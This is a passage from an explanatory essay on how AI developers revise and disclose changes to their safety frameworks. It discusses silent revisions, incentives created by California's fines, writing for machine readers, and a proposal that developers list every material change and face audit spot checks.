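Zhu weighs two explanations from the sociology of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, a term from Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In a large organisation, specialists each see their own part of the work and nobody sees all of it. The people who write a changelog describe the changes they meant to make, theme by theme, and miss many of the individual commitments that changed as a result. This would explain why a third of the changes are only partially announced, but not why weakenings are harder to see than strengthenings.

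The second explanation is decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Such an organisation would advertise new safeguards and say less about rules it had loosened. Zhu thinks decoupling better fits the difference in how weakenings and strengthenings are disclosed. However, that difference disappears under the lenient standard, so the evidence for decoupling is weaker than the evidence that changelogs are too general.

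Either explanation could be true without anyone having hidden anything. Zhu draws no conclusion about intent and suggests that changelog writers may just be enthusiastic about the new policies they worked on. "Silent" describes only what a reader can learn from the public record.

The Bank of Japan has shown a similar pattern. In *Strategic central bank communication*, Kawamura, Kobashi and colleagues (2019) analysed its monthly reports and found that ambiguous expressions tended to appear alongside negative ones, especially in recessions. They interpret this as the bank deliberately blurring its reports when it had bad news. Another possible explanation is that recessions are harder to predict, so an honest forecaster would use more ambiguous language during one. That explanation doesn't apply to a vague changelog, because developers know what they changed.

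### Writing for machine readers

Once writers know how a program will score their text, they can change the text to suit the program. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied whether companies do this in their financial filings. They estimated how many machine readers a company had from automated downloads of its filings and from how many of its shareholders were equipped with AI. Companies with more machine readers made their filings easier for computers to process and avoided language that algorithms treat as negative.

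This pattern alone doesn't prove that the companies were writing for machines, because companies that attract automated investors might differ in other ways or have had better news. Cao and colleagues therefore looked at what happened after Loughran and McDonald's word lists became available in 2011 and the language model BERT in 2018. Before 2011, companies could not have used the lists to decide which negative words to avoid.

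Suppose the listed negative words make up 2.0% of the text in two groups of companies' filings before the list is published. Afterwards, the share falls to 1.6% in the group with many machine readers and 1.9% in the group with few. The second group's 0.1-point fall is an estimate of what would have happened anyway, so the apparent effect of machine readers is the other 0.3 points of the first group's 0.4-point fall. In the real data, measured negative sentiment fell as machine readership rose, and the relationship was stronger among companies with more to gain. The BERT result matters for safety frameworks because it suggests that companies also adapt to language models, which are harder to game than word lists.

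A developer could easily raise its score on the earlier trial word list. The strict sample passage scored +0.50 because it had three restraint terms and one latitude term, "adjust the threshold". Changing "adjust" to "update" would remove the latitude term and raise the score to 3 ÷ 3 = +1.00, the maximum, but the developer could still change the threshold whenever it liked.

That edit probably wouldn't mislead a language model. But a developer could run the same model on its drafts and keep rewording them until the score improved. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) offers central banks a tool for a similar purpose. It uses language models to simulate 30 traders who differ in their attitudes to risk, biases and styles of interpretation, so that a bank can estimate how much volatility a draft statement would cause and reword it before release.

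There is less evidence that central banks already write for machines. In GlobalCapital's *Central bankers anticipate talking to robots*, Benoît Coeuré of the ECB predicts only that central bankers "may one day be tempted" to draft statements with algorithms in mind. In *Reading between the lines*, Federal Reserve policymaker Jefferson says he wants to use textual analysis to learn how people hear and act on the bank's communications. This might lead to different wording, but he does not describe any such change.

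Central banks have long compared possible wordings for human readers. The Federal Reserve's alternative drafts let its committee consider how each version would sound. *Making a Statement* reports that the details of this process have changed under Warsh. The practice doesn't show that the committee picks the draft that will surprise investors least.

Writing for machines can also help human readers. *Reading Is Not Using* (2026) cites research in which companies published more detailed information after a new rule made their disclosures easier to process. If developers expected researchers to trace every commitment, they might give each one a number and keep it across versions, which would make the versions easier for everyone to compare.

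The risk is greater if everyone uses the same scoring tool. The Bundesbank warns that reliance on AI to analyse its texts could reduce the diversity of opinion among readers. If one index became popular for scoring safety frameworks, a developer would only need to word its framework to suit that index. Researchers could use several models and publish each prompt only after scoring the latest version of a framework. They would then need to write a new prompt for the next version and rescore the earlier versions with it.

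It also helps to choose measures that a developer can improve only by doing something useful. The easiest way to lower the strict silent revision rate is to tell readers which commitments changed and how. The lenient rate is a worse target, because a developer could bring it close to zero by listing the sections it edited without describing any of the changes.

### When breaking a promise can lead to a fine

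Laws that enforce safety frameworks may encourage developers to promise less. California's fines of up to $1 million make a precise promise riskier than a vague one. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 10% chance of breaking a precise rule, but only a 1% chance that anyone could prove it had broken a vaguer version. The vaguer wording would reduce its expected fines by up to (0.10 − 0.01) × $1 million = $90,000.

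That is a tiny amount for these companies. Gallagher argues that the maximum fine does little to deter bad behaviour, given that Anthropic's annual revenue was approaching $20 billion when the article appeared. At that rate the company took in $90,000 about every two and a half minutes. Even if the fine is too small to make a developer keep its promises, it might change how the developer writes them, because keeping a promise can mean delaying a product, while adding "where appropriate" takes almost no effort. A proven violation could also do more damage than the fine, by harming the company's reputation or helping someone who is suing it.

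Anthropic's two policies may be an example of this incentive. In December 2025, shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. By this account, Anthropic's legally binding commitments are vague, unlike its detailed voluntary ones, so an auditor would probably find that the company had complied with the binding document. Researchers who score only the Responsible Scaling Policy could therefore miss the law's effect.

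The figures from before and after the law do not settle the question:

| | Before 1 January 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Strict silent revision rate | 60% (3 pairs) | 67% (5 pairs) |
| Share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them | 78% (6 pairs) | 72% (6 pairs) |

Silence became slightly more common and weakening slightly less common, but Zhu makes no causal claim because there were so few revisions before and after the law took effect. That date is also a poor dividing line, because xAI published one of the "before" versions just two days earlier, on 30 December 2025, and could well have written it with the law in mind.

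The law gives companies an incentive to make promises vaguer, but the weakening share also counts many other kinds of change. A better test would count only changes that replaced a firm verb or a clear threshold with a looser one, and would compare companies covered by the law with companies outside it. Zhu's published coding sheet records which aspect of each commitment changed, so a researcher could begin this test now but would need many more revisions to finish it.

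Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by relying less on rules that companies write for themselves. Gallagher points to American accounting standards, which an independent board writes under a federal regulator's supervision. According to the article, the policy analyst Dean Ball holds an opposing view that AI is changing too fast for legislators to define good standards, so technologists should take the lead. The two positions are partly compatible because an independent board could employ technologists.

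OpenAI has asked for a small step in this direction. In August 2026 it called on California to extend its AI law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). A developer can't loosen a statutory duty by revising its framework. But OpenAI also proposed a narrow definition of a serious incident, so companies can still try to limit their duties when legislators write the rules.

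### Public lists of broken promises

Publicity can create the same incentive as a fine. People who follow AI companies have proposed a public "wall of shame" to discourage developers from breaking their promises. Others object that such a list would punish the developers that promise most. A company that kept eighteen of its twenty checkable promises would appear on the list twice, while a company that made only two promises and kept both would not appear.

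One proposed solution is a table with a row for each thing developers ought to do. Each cell would show whether a company had done it, had only promised it, or had not even promised it. A broken promise would then never look worse than no promise. This protects companies that promise a lot, but it may go too far. Someone who relied on a broken promise may be worse off than if the company had said nothing, and a company could get credit for promises it never meant to keep. A separate mark for broken promises would let readers see both problems.

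A more basic criticism is that most existing commitments are so weak or vague that a company could comply with them and still be unsafe. If so, tracking compliance is less useful than assessing what companies do about safety.

The silent revision rate has a milder form of the same bias. A developer with many specific commitments has more to report each time it revises them, while one that promises only to "manage risks responsibly" may have nothing to report for years. Publishing the number of specific commitments next to the rate would make this difference visible.

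### A duty to list every change

Zhu proposes that the law should require developers to list every material change to a commitment, state its direction, and do so in a form that readers can check against the text. Developers can satisfy the current Californian and EU rules with a general description. Under the proposal, Microsoft's line about its "update cadence" might become:

> "Framework review: we will discuss improvements at least every twelve months. Previously: every six months. Direction: weaker."

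Listing every material change would take little work. At 30 words each, Anthropic could have listed all 86 material changes in version 3.0 in about 2,600 words, less than a fifth of what it wrote about the revision. A developer has to compare the old and new texts anyway to know what it has changed.

A developer could still comply in form only. Zhu suggests that a redline would meet the duty automatically, but warns that a developer could mark every edit and leave readers to find the important ones. After a complete rewrite, a redline might mark almost the whole document. A rule that accepts redlines should therefore require a list of the material changes too. Developers would also have a reason to treat awkward changes as immaterial, or to describe a weaker commitment as a "clarification".

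A changelog entry can look thorough and still be hard to use, as one in Anthropic's compliance framework does. For version 1.1, Anthropic wrote that it had revised the risk tiers in section 2.4 for all four categories of risk, to reflect its evolving threat models and capability assessments. It did not say whether the tiers became stricter, and readers could not check because Anthropic had withdrawn the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the document. A rule requiring developers to list changes would also need to require them to keep old versions public.

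Company reports suggest that more disclosure can bring little more information. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (2026) compared passages about AI in US company filings from 2017–2022 with those from 2023–2025. The number of passages grew about sixfold, but those describing AI in actual use grew only about threefold, so their share fell from roughly one in four to one in seven. Readers got more useful information in total but had to search through far more text to find it. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 30,000 US filings in which mentions of AI risks rose steeply while descriptions of companies' responses stayed generic. A developer's list of changes could fill up with trivial entries in the same way.

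Spot checks would make it harder for a developer to leave changes off its list. An auditor could pick commitments at random from the old version and trace each one to the new version. About 57% of the commitments Zhu traced had changed materially. At that rate, a sample of 35 would contain about 20 material changes. If the developer had omitted a fifth of its changes from the list, the chance of finding at least one omission among those 20 would be 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%. The auditor would also need to sample the new version, because additions do not appear in the old one.

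The EU's AI Office could begin such checks without a new law, since companies that have signed the code already send the office every update. Auditors could not use the checks to judge whether the listed changes were wise, and a developer could honestly disclose that it was weakening fifty commitments and still go ahead. But the public would learn of the changes in time to object, which has not been possible with most changelogs so far.
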